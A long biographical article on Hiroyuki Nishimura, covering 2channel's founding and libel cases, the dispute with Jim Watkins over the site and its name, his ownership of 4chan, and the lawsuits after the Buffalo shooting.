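# Hiroyuki Nishimura's career: 2channel, Niconico, 4chan and public commentary

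## Founding and running 2channel, 1999 to 2009

Hiroyuki Nishimura (born 1976) is a Japanese internet entrepreneur, author and commentator, known to most people in Japan simply as Hiroyuki. In 1999 he founded 2channel, an anonymous message board that became the country's largest online forum, and since 2015 he has owned 4chan, the best-known English-language site of this kind. He lost a string of libel suits over what users wrote on 2channel and said openly that he would not pay the damages, yet he later became a bestselling author and appeared regularly on Japanese television.

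2channel was a textboard, a site where people posted in text-only threads without registering and usually without giving a name. Each board had a subject, such as pets or programming, and each thread within it was one conversation. A new reply normally moved its thread to the top of the list, so busy threads stayed in view and neglected ones sank. 4chan, which was partly inspired by 2channel, is an imageboard, which works in much the same way but builds its threads around posted pictures. Users of either kind of site have no profile to maintain, and readers often cannot tell whether two posts come from the same person.

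Nishimura opened 2channel on 30 May 1999 from a student apartment at the University of Central Arkansas in Conway. He was studying abroad from Chuo University in Tokyo, which is why some accounts of the founding place him at Chuo and others in Conway. Suzuki's *Who was Hiroyuki Nishimura?* says he was in the United States in 1999, during his third year, and quotes his reason for making the site: "to kill time". He took his psychology degree from Chuo the following year. When he opened the site, he already had a small business, Tokyo Access, a limited partnership he had set up in 1998 to build websites and systems.

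2channel took its name and format from Amezou, a textboard dating from 1997. Nishimura advertised his new site there as Amezou's second channel. Within weeks, Amezou's servers were struggling under their traffic, and many of its users moved to 2channel.

Two decades later, judges considered how much of 2channel was Nishimura's own work when he fought over the site's name with a company on the side of Jim Watkins, the American who had hosted it. His opponents called the early 2channel one of many Amezou imitations. Nishimura replied that he had worked out the division into some 300 boards himself, along with a design that could carry heavy traffic on cheap machines. In Courts of Japan's *商標権侵害差止等請求控訴事件、同附帯控訴事件* (2023), an appeal in the trademark case, the judges found that he had prepared the programs and the rented servers himself before opening the site around May 1999. Suzuki describes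 Nishimura as someone who improves other engineers' products, which seems a fair summary of the founding.

### How the site ran

To post, a visitor chose a board, opened a thread and typed a message. The form did not ask for a name, email address or user ID. By September 2001 there were about 330 boards, most with several hundred threads. Software numbered the posts in each thread from 1 upwards. At first Nishimura also generally kept no record of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. He advertised this on his instruction page, telling people they could post from the office or from school because nobody would know where a message came from.

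Nishimura defended anonymity in a 2003 interview with Japan Media Review. He argued that user IDs turn a discussion into a game of criticising people, and that long-standing members gain an authority that newcomers hesitate to challenge. Without names, he said, all information starts equal and only an accurate argument will work. His theory covers arguments between users but leaves out the people they talk about.

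Threads closed at 1,000 posts, and anyone who wanted to carry on started a new one. This limit also helped create a paid product, because closed threads went into an archive that ordinary visitors could not freely read. From about 2002, Watkins's company, N.T. Technology, sold a "2channel viewer" that gave access to the archive. It cost ¥3,600 a year in 2013.

N.T. Technology received the money from the viewer, roughly $100,000 a month, according to the 2023 trademark judgment. Advertising income went to Tokyo Plus, which Nishimura headed. In about 2002, he and Watkins agreed that $20,000 a month of the advertising income should go on to N.T. Technology, at least for the time being. They later disagreed about whether this payment was a hosting fee or a partner's share.

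Moderation cost almost nothing because the moderators, called "deleters", were unpaid. People who wanted the role emailed Nishimura, and he appointed those he thought suitable. There were about 180 deleters in 2002 and about 300 in 2008. A few other volunteers repaired and extended the software. Deleters could remove posts but were not obliged to, and the site's rules made Nishimura, as administrator, solely responsible for their decisions.

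The deleters' guidelines sorted people into three classes. The first was politicians, entertainers and convicted criminals, and deleters left abuse of them up unless Nishimura ruled otherwise. The second was people whose work related to a board's subject. Abuse of them could stay up if it served the public interest or came from someone directly involved. The third was private individuals, and deleters were supposed to remove any abuse that identified them. For companies, the guidelines mostly listed what deleters would leave up. Anyone who wanted a post removed had to open a public thread on a special board and give the address, the post numbers and the reasons. Deleters might ignore a request in any other form.

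These arrangements kept costs low as the site grew. Users wrote about 800,000 posts a day in mid-2001, or about 4,400 for each deleter, and about 2.5 million a day by 2007. In 2008 the site brought in more than ¥100 million (then about $1 million) a year. When Lisa Katayama of Wired asked Nishimura that year about earning so much from a volunteer-run site, he compared himself to someone who opens a convenience store in front of a railway station. By 2010 the site had about 10 million users a month.

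### A hijacking and a love story

2channel first drew wide public attention in May 2000, when a 17-year-old boy who had announced his plans on the site hijacked a highway bus in Kyushu, in southern Japan, and killed a passenger. The judges in the trademark case cited the hijacking as one reason the site became nationally known. By about 2002, its user numbers were rising steeply. Similar threats recurred, and by 2010 police handled them routinely. Officers who found one would ask for the poster's IP address, according to The Japan Times' *2channel's success rests on anonymity* (2010).

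Four years after the hijacking, a shy man who had met a woman on a train asked users of a 2channel board for single men how to see her again, and reported back as strangers coached him through the courtship. The story, *Densha Otoko* ("Train Man"), became a book, a television drama and a film that sold more than two million tickets in its first 40 days. The essay *Two-Tiered Japanese Blogs* notes that the man never came forward to take credit, although he could have become famous. Because he stayed anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how much of the romance happened.

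Much of the site's traffic fell between these two cases. The Independent's *Japan's top web forum an outlet for free speech -- and hate* credited it with allowing discussion of subjects that were awkward to raise on other Japanese forums, such as the royal family and gay and lesbian life, and reported that companies read it to learn what customers thought of them. It also reported sexist and xenophobic posts, many aimed at Chinese and Korean people.

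### The animal hospital case

By August 2008 Nishimura had faced more than a hundred lawsuits over defamatory posts. An early claim for damages, which the Tokyo District Court decided on 26 June 2002, shows the legal problem best because the judges had hardly any statute to guide them and had to reason from how the site worked. The full text is available as Courts of Japan's *損害賠償等請求事件* (2002).

In January 2001 someone opened a thread on 2channel's pets board to denounce crooked animal hospitals. Over the following months anonymous users attacked one hospital and the vet who ran it. They called him a quack and mentally ill, wrote that the hospital stank and told him to die. In June they began a "Part 2" thread. The vet had never used 2channel and learned of the first thread from a friend in May. He asked three times on the deletion board for the posts to be deleted, but did not follow the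 prescribed form. Deleters removed only a few, and users mocked him for asking. In June his company sent Nishimura a formal letter listing the posts by number. In July the company and the vet sued Nishimura for ¥2.5 million each.

Nishimura mainly argued that he could not know whether the posts were true. Under Japanese law, even a true statement can be defamatory. The speaker escapes liability by showing that the matter is of public interest, that the purpose was to serve the public, and that the important facts are true or there was good reason to believe them. Nishimura argued that he had no duty to delete the posts while these points remained unclear, and that the hospital had to prove the posts false. He added that freedom of expression covers anonymous speech.

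The court first found that Nishimura had the power to remove posts, because he had written the deletion rules and appointed the deleters. The victims could only ask these volunteers to act. The volunteers had no obligation to them and worked from guidelines that the judges found too vague to make the result predictable. The victims also could not pursue the people who posted, because Nishimura kept no connection records. The judges thought it easy to foresee that a board run this way would attract a great deal of defamation.

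The judges accepted that nobody could watch 800,000 posts a day, so they required an operator to act only once he knew, or could have known, of a defamatory post. He then had to delete it or take similar action at once. Nishimura had known of the earlier posts since the letter arrived on 22 June 2001, and of the later ones since he received the court papers that listed them. The posts were still up when hearings closed in April 2002.

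The ruling's boldest step was to make Nishimura prove that the posts were true and in the public interest, although he had written none of them. The judges reasoned that he had left the victims with nobody else to sue, and that it would be unfair to make them prove a negative as well. This is the part of the ruling most open to objection. An operator who has no idea whether a vet is incompetent will seldom be able to prove it, so his safe course is to delete whatever draws a complaint, including pet owners' honest warnings. The judges' answer was that when records are missing, an operator who has made the authors untraceable stands in for them, at least in part.

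A new law limiting the liability of internet providers came into force a month after the hearings closed. The judges said it would not have helped Nishimura, since he knew about the posts and could have removed them. They awarded the company and the vet ¥2 million each and ordered the defamatory posts deleted. But they found no evidence that he had joined in the mockery, and found that his newsletter about the trial, which went to about 70,000 subscribers, had merely reported what both sides said in court.

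He appealed, and the Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeal on 25 December 2002. Okamura's survey of Japanese case law on information networks, *わが国における情報ネットワーク関連判例の動向*, lists the arguments that failed. One was that people abused online can reply, so there is no defamation. Another was that a court should not hold his lack of connection records against him, because lawmakers had considered a duty to keep them and decided against it.

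Courts applied the same principle in other cases. Okamura records a 2001 order to delete posts about the insurer Nippon Life, and two defeats for Nishimura in the summer of 2003, one against a professional mahjong player and one over posts about the company DHC. Tokyo High Court's *著作権侵害差止等請求控訴事件* (2005) extended the principle to copyright, after users had copied out an interview from a book. It reversed a ruling in Nishimura's favour and awarded ¥450,000 to a manga artist and ¥750,000 to the publisher Shogakukan. The court explained in its summary that an operator who learns of a possible infringement should question the poster where possible, and delete the material at once where the infringement is obvious.

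### Losing without paying

Nishimura told Wired in 2008 that he would delete something if a court told him to. "I just haven't complied with demands to pay money," he said. He asked whether a mobile phone company would feel responsible when one of its customers received a threatening call.

The comparison with a phone company is partly sound. Nishimura carried far more messages than anyone could check, as the court in the animal hospital case had accepted. But a post, unlike a threatening call, stays up for later visitors to read, and Nishimura could remove it. The court had begun its reasoning from this point. A phone company also generally knows which line a call came from, whereas in 2001 Nishimura had deliberately avoided knowing where posts came from.

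This last difference later narrowed. The trademark judges quoted a passage from one of Nishimura's books in which he wrote that the site's systems had come to handle the release of access logs after a murder threat more or less without him. Such logs give a victim someone other than the operator to pursue, which weakens one of the court's grounds for holding the operator liable, but they don't help the plaintiffs who had already won.

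The complainants' case rested on the imbalance between a named person and an anonymous crowd. *Inconvenient Society Resulting from the Overprotection of Personal Information*, an article from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, rejected more speech as the remedy for bad speech, arguing that it works only when both sides identify themselves. The article also wrongly predicted that poor posts would drive out good ones and 2channel would soon slide into oblivion. In *2channel*, a Japan Times column, Arudou (2009) called the site "the bullies' forum" and described it as part of a wider pattern of telling victims of bullying to put up with it and criticising those who fight back. Arudou was not a neutral observer, as he had been involved in a lawsuit against Nishimura.

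Nishimura could lose so often and keep his money because a Japanese court that orders one private party to pay another does not collect the sum. The winner has to find something the loser owns, such as a bank account, and ask a court to seize it. In the animal hospital case, the judges let the plaintiffs start this process immediately, without waiting for an appeal, but Nishimura was hard to collect from. Mainichi Daily News' *Operator of notorious bulletin board lost in cyber space* (2006) described thick bundles of legal letters sticking out of the postbox at a Tokyo flat where nobody seemed to have lived for some time. The article has a tabloid tone and is better evidence of his reputation than of where he was.

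The route the money took is a better-supported explanation for the unpaid awards. Advertisers paid Tokyo Plus, and a judgment against Nishimura personally does not by itself give creditors access to a company's account. It was also hard to say who owned the site. The Japan Times' *Who holds the deeds to gossip bulletin board 2channel* (2014), written after Watkins had taken control of the site, described this vagueness as a deliberate way of avoiding legal conflict. Ownership became even less clear in January 2009, when users were debating reports that Nishimura had passed the site to a company in Singapore (Salzberg, 2009, in *Japan*). Inability to pay is a poor explanation, at least for the awards taken individually. The ¥4 million award in the animal hospital case was less than a twentieth of the site's 2008 revenue.

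He also wrote books about the site and its troubles. In 2006, a year after losing the copyright appeal, he published a book with Kazuo Makino on learning copyright law through 2channel. *Why 2channel Can't Be Crushed* followed in June 2007 and *Why I Left 2channel* in May 2009.

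## Niconico and the loss of 2channel, 2005 to 2017

While running 2channel, Nishimura also sat on the board of Niwango, a subsidiary of the listed telecommunications and media company Dwango. In December 2006 Niwango launched Niconico, a video site where viewers' comments scroll across the picture. Each comment is tied to a moment in the video, so someone watching alone months later still sees other people's jokes at the scene that prompted them. The site attracted many of 2channel's users, who were already used to exchanging short, anonymous comments.

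Some profiles call Nishimura the creator of Niconico or one of its main engineers, but the records of his later court fight over 2channel support only the title of director. In that case he described himself as a director of a Dwango subsidiary, and the judges quoted a 2011 dictionary of current terms that listed him on Niwango's board. He may well have helped shape the service, but being a director doesn't show that he built it.

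He resigned in February 2013. Two months earlier, Tokyo police had sent prosecutors a case against him over drug advertisements on 2channel. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one. The two roles had been awkward to combine. In the 2023 trademark appeal, which Courts of Japan publishes in full, Nishimura said he had put 2channel's web address in another company's name partly because it looked bad for a director of a listed company's subsidiary to be running the site.

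### Who controlled 2channel

The registered holder of a web address may not be the business that runs the site. The first-instance trademark judgment of December 2019, also on the Courts of Japan site, shows that the registered holder of 2ch.net changed repeatedly.

| Date of entry | Registered holder of 2ch.net | Administrative contact |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2000 | "2ch", Tokyo | Tokyo Access |
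| 10 May 2005 | "2ch", Tokyo | Jim Watkins |
| 6 February 2006 | N.T. Technology, United States | Jim Watkins |
| 3 April 2006 | Monsters Inc, Tokyo | Nishimura |
| 2 January 2009 | Packet Monster, Singapore | A person in Singapore |
| 3 May 2012 | Race Queen, Philippines | Jim Watkins |

Nishimura wrote on his blog on 2 January 2009 that he had finally finished handing 2channel over, after several trips abroad for talks. In *Why I Left 2channel* he named Packet Monster as the new owner and described himself as an adviser to the site, or just another user. He also wrote that he had set up the earlier Monsters company only because he wanted the firm in the film *Monsters, Inc.* to exist.

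The registration and Nishimura's own book both indicate that 2channel went to Packet Monster, rather than to Niwango, the recipient named in one profile. He accepted awards as 2channel's administrator in December 2004 and December 2005, which conflicts with other profiles that date his exit to 2002.

The buyer, Packet Monster, was a company Nishimura himself had set up in Singapore in October 2008. It had capital of one Singapore dollar and a single share, which he held. By August 2013, company records listed other people as its officers and shareholders.

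In November 2011 and March 2012, police searched Nishimura's home and the offices of Mirai Kensaku Brazil, another company of which he was a director. They suspected him of helping drug dealers by leaving advertisements for stimulants on 2channel. They sent the case to prosecutors in December 2012, having concluded that he was still effectively in charge of the site because he received advertising income and senior staff emailed him about how to handle deletion requests. Prosecutors decided in March 2013 not to charge him.

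In August 2013 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that Nishimura had given 2channel away for nothing but had received about ¥350 million of its advertising income since the handover, through Tokyo Plus and Packet Monster. Tax officials found that he had failed to declare about ¥100 million, and he paid about ¥30 million in tax.

Nishimura's account of when he gave up 2channel changed between lawsuits. In February 2013 Mirai Kensaku Brazil sued the Tokyo and Osaka authorities over the searches and argued that Nishimura had given up the site in 2009. In the trademark case he argued that he had run it until 2014 and that Packet Monster was a paper company he owned. The appeal judges largely accepted the second account. They did not find enough evidence of a real transfer in 2009, and they found several signs that it had been nominal.

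### The card leak and the lockout

In August 2013 a hacker released the personal details of more than 74,000 people who had paid for 2channel services. The data included names, addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and it exposed some well-known people as the authors of anonymous posts. Watkins apologised on behalf of N.T. Technology and blamed a cyber attack. The company lost the income from its paid archive service, the 2channel viewer, which it had to suspend.

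Watkins's side later argued in court that revenue from the viewer had also paid for the servers, so the leak put 2channel itself at risk. After the leak, Watkins and Nishimura negotiated over how much advertising money Tokyo Plus should send to N.T. Technology. The payments had already grown. Tokyo Plus sent at least $520,000 between May 2011 and October 2012, or about $29,000 a month, and $330,000 between July 2013 and mid-February 2014, or about $45,000 a month.

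Watkins was in a strong position because he controlled both the servers and the web address. A host can lock a customer out by changing the server passwords while the site keeps running for the public. According to Nishimura, 2channel had nearly closed in August 2001, when the man who had brought in N.T. Technology's servers switched them off one by one because traffic was too heavy. A customer with a backup can usually move to another host and point the web address at the new servers, but only with the cooperation of whoever controls the address's registration. Since May 2012, the registered holder of 2ch.net had been Race Queen, a Philippine company that Watkins had helped to fund.

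On 19 February 2014 N.T. Technology changed the passwords without Nishimura's permission, locking him out of its servers. From that day it also took the advertising income, which was about $150,000 in March. It sent Tokyo Plus an invoice, dated 19 February, for $50,000 of "Internet Services". Tokyo Plus paid on 21 February, but Nishimura did not regain access. By 5 March Race Queen's name and address were at the bottom of 2channel's home page, and Watkins had taken over as administrator.

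2ch.net had already been in Race Queen's name for 21 months at the time of the lockout, though many accounts describe these events as the seizure of a domain. The lockout gave Watkins the advertising money and sole control of the main servers, and the registration kept Nishimura from taking the address elsewhere.

Watkins said that Nishimura owed him money and could no longer cover the hosting costs because of income lost after the leak. Nishimura said he had paid in full and called the takeover illegal. The payment records favour Nishimura's account, since Tokyo Plus was sending larger sums than before and settled the last invoice within two days. But the two men had no written contract, so it is hard to establish what Nishimura owed.

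In the trademark case, Watkins's side relied more on the argument that 2channel was a joint business to which Nishimura no longer contributed, and that N.T. Technology had only updated the list of people with access. It also said that Nishimura had repeatedly told the police and the public that he was no longer involved with the site. Nishimura therefore had to explain why his own 2009 announcement did not undermine his case.

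### Two sites and many copies

Nishimura responded by opening 2ch.sc, which copied all of 2channel and added new posts as they appeared on 2ch.net. Few people posted on the copy itself. By July 2020, 2ch.sc's own figures showed about 5,700 posts a day, while those of the original site, by then renamed, showed about 2.7 million a day at weekends.

Other people had been copying 2channel's threads for years. The site published them in a format that software could easily read, and "summary blogs" selected the liveliest ones, edited them and sold advertising beside them. Some of these blogs had more than 100 million page views a month. Many users resented bloggers earning money from posts that users had written for free, and in 2007 Nishimura added a board on which every post carried a notice forbidding reproduction.

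Watkins had a commercial reason to go further, because the blogs drew readers away from his advertisements. In March 2014 he extended the notice to many popular boards. A year later he restricted access to the thread data, so 2channel reading apps had to fetch it through an interface he controlled.

### The complaint to WIPO

Nishimura also tried to recover the name. He applied to register the Japanese name for "2channel" as a trademark in January 2013, while still saying publicly that he had left the site. He applied for "2ch" in March 2014, five weeks after the lockout. The Japan Patent Office registered both trademarks in spring 2016.

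On 23 May 2016 he took his claim to 2ch.net to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that arbitrates disputes over web addresses. Its procedure deals with cybersquatting, which is registering an address in bad faith to exploit someone else's trademark. A complainant must prove that the address is identical or confusingly similar to their trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the address, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith.

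In WIPO's *Hiroyuki Nishimura v. Contact Privacy Inc. Customer 0111730701 / Jim Watkins* (2016), a three-member panel agreed that the address was identical to Nishimura's "2ch" trademark. But Race Queen had held the address and run a bulletin board there for years before he registered the mark. Nishimura said he had owned the business since 1999, but the panel found he had supplied no evidence. It therefore rejected the complaint without deciding whether Race Queen had acted in bad faith.

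Nishimura's best evidence may have been an email he submitted too late. It was dated 30 April 2012, three days before Race Queen became the registered holder, and in it Watkins's side agreed to "change this to what you want, after this ordeal is over". The panel said it could not tell what change the writer meant, and that the email would not have altered the result. Police had searched Nishimura's home the month before, so the "ordeal" may have been the drug investigation. If so, the email supports his later claim that he had only borrowed Race Queen's name.

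The panel added that a court might be a better place for any business dispute between the two sides. It had decided only that Nishimura had not proved cybersquatting, though the remark is sometimes taken as a finding about who owned 2channel.

### The Japanese lawsuits

Tokyo Plus had already gone to court in 2014, asking N.T. Technology to return $1.128 million. Tokyo Plus said it had paid $1.868 million between February 2011 and February 2014, part of it as an advance on future server management. The sum it claimed equals what it had paid above the $20,000 a month agreed in about 2002.

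The Tokyo District Court ruled for Tokyo Plus in June 2018, but the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in April 2019. The judges saw no basis for treating $20,000 as the fixed price of server management. They thought it more natural that N.T. Technology had asked for increases and Tokyo Plus had agreed. They also considered N.T. Technology more than a server manager and said they could understand why it called the arrangement a joint business.

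Nishimura's trademark suit against Race Queen raised a similar question. Japanese law allows a business to keep using a name if customers associated the name with it before someone else applied for the trademark. In December 2019 the Tokyo District Court decided that Race Queen had this right. The judges reasoned that running a huge forum depended on managing the servers and improving the software, and that N.T. Technology had been doing this as its own business since at least 2002. They refused Nishimura damages but ordered Race Queen not to use the two names in future.

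The appeal judges disagreed on 26 January 2023. In its summary of the ruling, the Intellectual Property High Court (2023) explained that the public knew the 2channel name nationwide by 2006, and that Nishimura was then the person providing the service. He had opened the site, and the volunteer programmers worked with his permission or that of someone he had approved. His company collected the advertising income.

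The judges gave little weight to the evidence for Watkins's side. They reasoned that supplying servers does not make a company the operator of a site, and that the registration of 2ch.net had changed too often to show who ran it. The viewer was optional, since people could read current threads and post without it. Watkins's side also relied on years of programming by the head of the Japanese company Zero, who had first offered Nishimura the N.T. Technology servers in 2000. The judges found no proof that he had done this work on N.T. Technology's behalf.

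This is the more convincing of the two rulings on the name, because a contractor can do most of the technical work on a site without owning the business. The judges were less thorough about the idea of a joint business, saying only that the 2019 remark covered the viewer and other related services as well as the forum. Their finding was also awkward for Nishimura, because if he was still running 2channel after 2009, he could have dealt with complaints about what people posted there.

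The judges estimated his loss at ¥5 million a month from the lockout until 30 September 2017 and awarded him ¥217 million. They cancelled the order against using the names because Race Queen had stopped using them, and for the same reason refused to bar it from using 2ch.net. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Hiroyuki Wins in 2-chan Lawsuit* reported his complaint that, after nine years, the hijacker had really won. It also reported that people online were contrasting the award with the libel damages he had not paid, and quoted a legal expert who doubted that Race Queen would readily pay.

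### From 2channel to 5channel

The period of damages ended because the site changed its name. On 1 October 2017, during the trademark suit, 2channel became 5channel and moved to 5ch.net. Race Queen had handed the site to Loki Technology, another company that Watkins chaired. According to a notice on the site, the new name would avoid unnecessary disputes over rights. Watkins's son Ron had registered "5channel" as a trademark the year before.

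The old address still forwarded visitors to the site. For a time they first saw an animation of a dog-like creature kicking a "2" to pieces and a "5" taking its place. Nishimura sued Loki Technology and four others over the forwarding, asking for ¥360 million plus ¥5 million a month. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the claim in July 2025, in a judgment published on the Courts of Japan site.

He appealed for a reduced sum of ¥100 million and lost again on 23 December 2025. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan IP Court rejects trademark appeal in 2ch forum dispute*, reported the central point, that forwarding visitors behind the scenes is not use of a trademark. Nishimura had tried to avoid this problem by treating the forwarding and the animation as a single act. According to the appeal ruling, also published by Courts of Japan, the judges found that the animation did not resemble his "2ch" mark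 in look, sound or meaning, because it identified the site as 5channel, not 2channel.

In March 2026, Watkins published an email in which the registrar Epik said it had suspended 5ch.net over animal cruelty content, and the forum moved to 5ch.io.

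## Buying and owning 4chan since 2015

4chan descends from 2channel by way of another Japanese site, Futaba Channel. When 2channel looked likely to close in August 2001, some of its users set up Futaba as a refuge, and it grew into an imageboard. In 2003 Christopher Poole, a 15-year-old in New York who called himself "moot", took Futaba's open source code, ran the Japanese text through an online translator and opened 4chan. He meant it for Western anime fans, but it soon had boards on subjects from cooking to politics. Its users produced many of the internet's best-known jokes and some notorious harassment campaigns.

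Poole had trouble paying for 4chan. Many companies did not want their advertisements beside pornography and abuse, and in February 2009 he was $20,000 in debt. From 2012 he sold a "4chan pass", which let buyers post without solving the puzzle that keeps out spam software. He stepped down as administrator in January 2015, citing the stress of controversies such as Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry that 4chan users had helped to organise.

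On 21 September 2015 Poole announced that he had sold 4chan to Nishimura, without disclosing the terms. He described Nishimura as one of the few people who had run a community of that size for so long, and as the founder of the site from which 4chan ultimately descended. Nishimura had lost control of 2channel 19 months earlier, and at the time of the sale he was also editor of Variety Japan, the Japanese edition of the American entertainment magazine. He seems to have had modest plans for 4chan, and a year later he wrote that he had tried to "keep 4chan as is".

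### Who paid for it

The terms of the purchase became public only because of an investigation into a mass shooting. After a gunman who had used 4chan killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the state's Attorney General demanded the partnership agreement behind the purchase. WIRED obtained the agreement through a freedom of information request and published it in 2023.

The purchase totalled $8 million. Nishimura put in $800,000 of his own money, and Good Smile, a Japanese company that makes anime figurines, put in $2.4 million for 30 per cent. Sources differ on the other $4.8 million. WIRED reported that it came through Nishimura's company and traced the money to Dwango, the company behind Niconico. Morrissy's (2023) summary for Anime News Network, *WIRED: Good Smile Company Invested US$2.4 Million in 4chan*, instead describes it as Dwango's own investment.

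The difference affects who controlled 4chan. Good Smile's stake matched its share of the money exactly. If the other stakes did too, Nishimura and his company held 70 per cent on WIRED's account, while on Morrissy's he held only 10 per cent. WIRED's version fits better with the fact that he went on to act as the site's owner. On either account, he personally supplied a tenth of the money, and most of the rest came from a group that had a subsidiary where he was a director until 2013. Poole may not have received all of the money, since Gizmodo described Good Smile's contribution as funding to keep the site going while it changed hands.

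WIRED first reported the connection in May 2022, based on documents about a nondisclosure agreement involving Nishimura, Good Smile and Dwango. Good Smile denied WIRED's account of its role, but Nishimura confirmed a relationship with the company. The agreement is better evidence than either response because investigators got it from 4chan.

Nishimura is still 4chan's publicly acknowledged owner. An American firm, 4chan Community Support LLC, answers to regulators and courts, but that does not show who holds the shares. It is unclear whether Good Smile kept its 30 per cent stake after the publicity.

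### Running the site

By 2022 4chan had more than 22 million visitors a month, about half of them in the United States. It made little money for a site with that much traffic. In an October 2016 post titled "Winter is Coming", Nishimura told users that he could no longer afford servers and network traffic. He offered them three options: smaller images and fewer boards, more intrusive advertising, or more sales of the 4chan pass.

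Most advertising companies had blacklisted 4chan, so in November 2018 Nishimura moved the work-safe boards, which advertisers might accept, to a new address, 4channel.org. The rest stayed at 4chan.org. By the end of 2023 all the boards were back at the old address. 4chan gave no reason, but the new address had probably not brought in enough mainstream advertising to be worth keeping.

Moderation cost little, as it had at 2channel. In 2011 Poole put the number of volunteer moderators at about 20. "Janitors" ranked below them and could delete posts and suggest bans. Nishimura inherited this system but paid the person in charge of it. According to documents that 4chan gave the Attorney General, the site agreed in 2015 to pay a managing moderator, known online as RapeApe, $3,000 a month, and the fee had risen to $4,400 by May 2022. He also tried to persuade the advertising platform Bid.Glass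 to come back after it dropped the site over the Buffalo shooting.

Current and former moderators told Vice in 2020 that Nishimura was "hands-off" and left moderation mainly to RapeApe, whom they accused of using 4chan to recruit for the far right. Neither man responded. The payments support the claim that Nishimura had delegated moderation, but they do not prove anything about RapeApe's motives. Nishimura wrote the announcements about money and web addresses himself, so he seems to have managed the business and let someone else decide what stayed up.

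Gianluca Stringhini, who teaches engineering at Boston University, said in 2024 that 4chan's moderators appeared to remove only clearly illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images. But in May 2026, 4chan deleted a whole board after claims that people were using it to request deepfakes (AI-made fake pictures) of naked celebrities.

### The Buffalo shooting

The gunman, 18-year-old Payton Gendron, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo on 14 May 2022. He streamed the attack live on Twitch. He believed in the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that someone is deliberately replacing white populations with people of other races.

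Letitia James, the Attorney General, published her findings in October 2022. By Gendron's own account, he started browsing 4chan out of boredom during the pandemic, and a short clip he saw there of the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, led him towards his own attack. James's office concluded that the site's anonymity and its refusal to moderate meaningfully had made it a breeding ground for racist radicalisation. It expected no serious change from 4chan unless the law changed, and recommended that online services keep their legal immunity only if they take reasonable steps against unlawful content.

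These findings rely heavily on what Gendron wrote before the attack for an audience he hoped to inspire. But he gave much the same account after pleading guilty, saying in court in 2023 that he "believed what I read online and acted out of ...", as Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*.

### The families' lawsuits

Survivors and victims' relatives filed four lawsuits. The defendants included Meta, Google, Reddit, Discord, Amazon and 4chan. *Joint Memorandum ISO MTD Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a defence filing, also lists three Good Smile companies on its title page.

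The main obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. American courts have generally applied this protection even when the service knows about the post. Owning an American forum therefore gave Nishimura a much stronger defence than he had in Japan, where he lost the animal hospital case because he knew about the posts and left them up.

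To get around Section 230, the families argued that the platforms were defective products because the companies had designed them to be addictive, and that addiction had left an isolated teenager open to radicalisation. A trial judge let the claims proceed in March 2024, but an appeal court reversed the decision in July 2025 by three votes to two. The majority thought it implausible that addictive features could have caused mass murder regardless of what Gendron was reading, so they treated the claims as an attempt to hold the companies liable for other people's posts. They wrote that allowing this would "result in the end of the Internet as we know it", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *New York Court Blocks Suit Against Social Media Giants* (2025).

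When the families took the case to the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, the New York State Attorney General (2026) filed a brief supporting them. The office argued that features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications are the company's own design and express no opinion, so neither Section 230 nor the constitutional right to free speech protects them. It took no position on whether the features caused the shooting.

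The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argued in a brief that removing immunity from recommendation algorithms altogether would do great damage to speech online (*Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). It would have kept the immunity unless a platform contributed to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying what users said.

This dispute had little to do with 4chan. The site has no personalised feed, and its threads rise when someone replies to them, as 2channel's did. The families' theory was designed for more elaborate products, and this gap decided the case against 4chan.

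On 23 November 2026 the Court of Appeals dismissed the claims against all the platforms. The judges split four to three over Meta, Google and Reddit, with the majority holding that Gendron's crime was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how those companies had designed their services. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the complaints never specified what was addictive about 4chan, and that the dissenting judges agreed the claim against it had to fail. The Attorney General had singled out 4chan in 2022 for doing little to control its users, but the lawsuits depended on how much a platform did to hold users' attention.

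The ruling does not clear 4chan of influencing Gendron, because the judges considered that question only for the larger platforms. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, accepted that the families had properly alleged that those platforms were addictive by design. But she knew of no case in which a court had found that provocative content caused someone to commit a violent crime, and she noted how carefully Gendron had planned the attack. She also worried that liability based on a correlation between using a site and committing a crime would have almost no limit.

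Techdirt's opinion piece *NY Appeals Court* goes further in 4chan's defense, asserting that there was no evidence at all linking the platforms to the attack and that politicians used them to distract from their own failures. This is too strong, given what Gendron said in court. The sounder objection is that millions of people use 4chan every month and almost none of them kill anyone, so reading the site cannot by itself explain the crime. It could still have been the deciding factor for one isolated teenager.

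The free-speech defence does not depend on who is right about the cause. The US First Amendment protects most racist speech, including conspiracy theories. A site that had to pay for the effects of legal posts would have good reason to delete far more than threats and incitement. The animal hospital ruling had given Nishimura the same incentive.

The litigation may not be over. A lawyer for one family told Peltz that they were considering their options. 4chan also has a separate appeal in the lower appeal court. A January order in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Appellate Division, Fourth Department, 2026) postponed 4chan's next filing until 30 days after the Court of Appeals ruled, which means late December 2026. Good Smile's position also remains publicly unresolved, because the November decision concerned only social media companies.

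### The 2025 hack

On 14 April 2025 a hacker broke into 4chan and knocked it offline for 11 days. The hacker announced the attack on soyjak.party, a rival imageboard, restored a board that 4chan had deleted, and apparently leaked the site's source code and the logins of people who had registered with an email address. The leak of logins was especially damaging because 4chan promises anonymity, though most users had never registered and had no login to leak.

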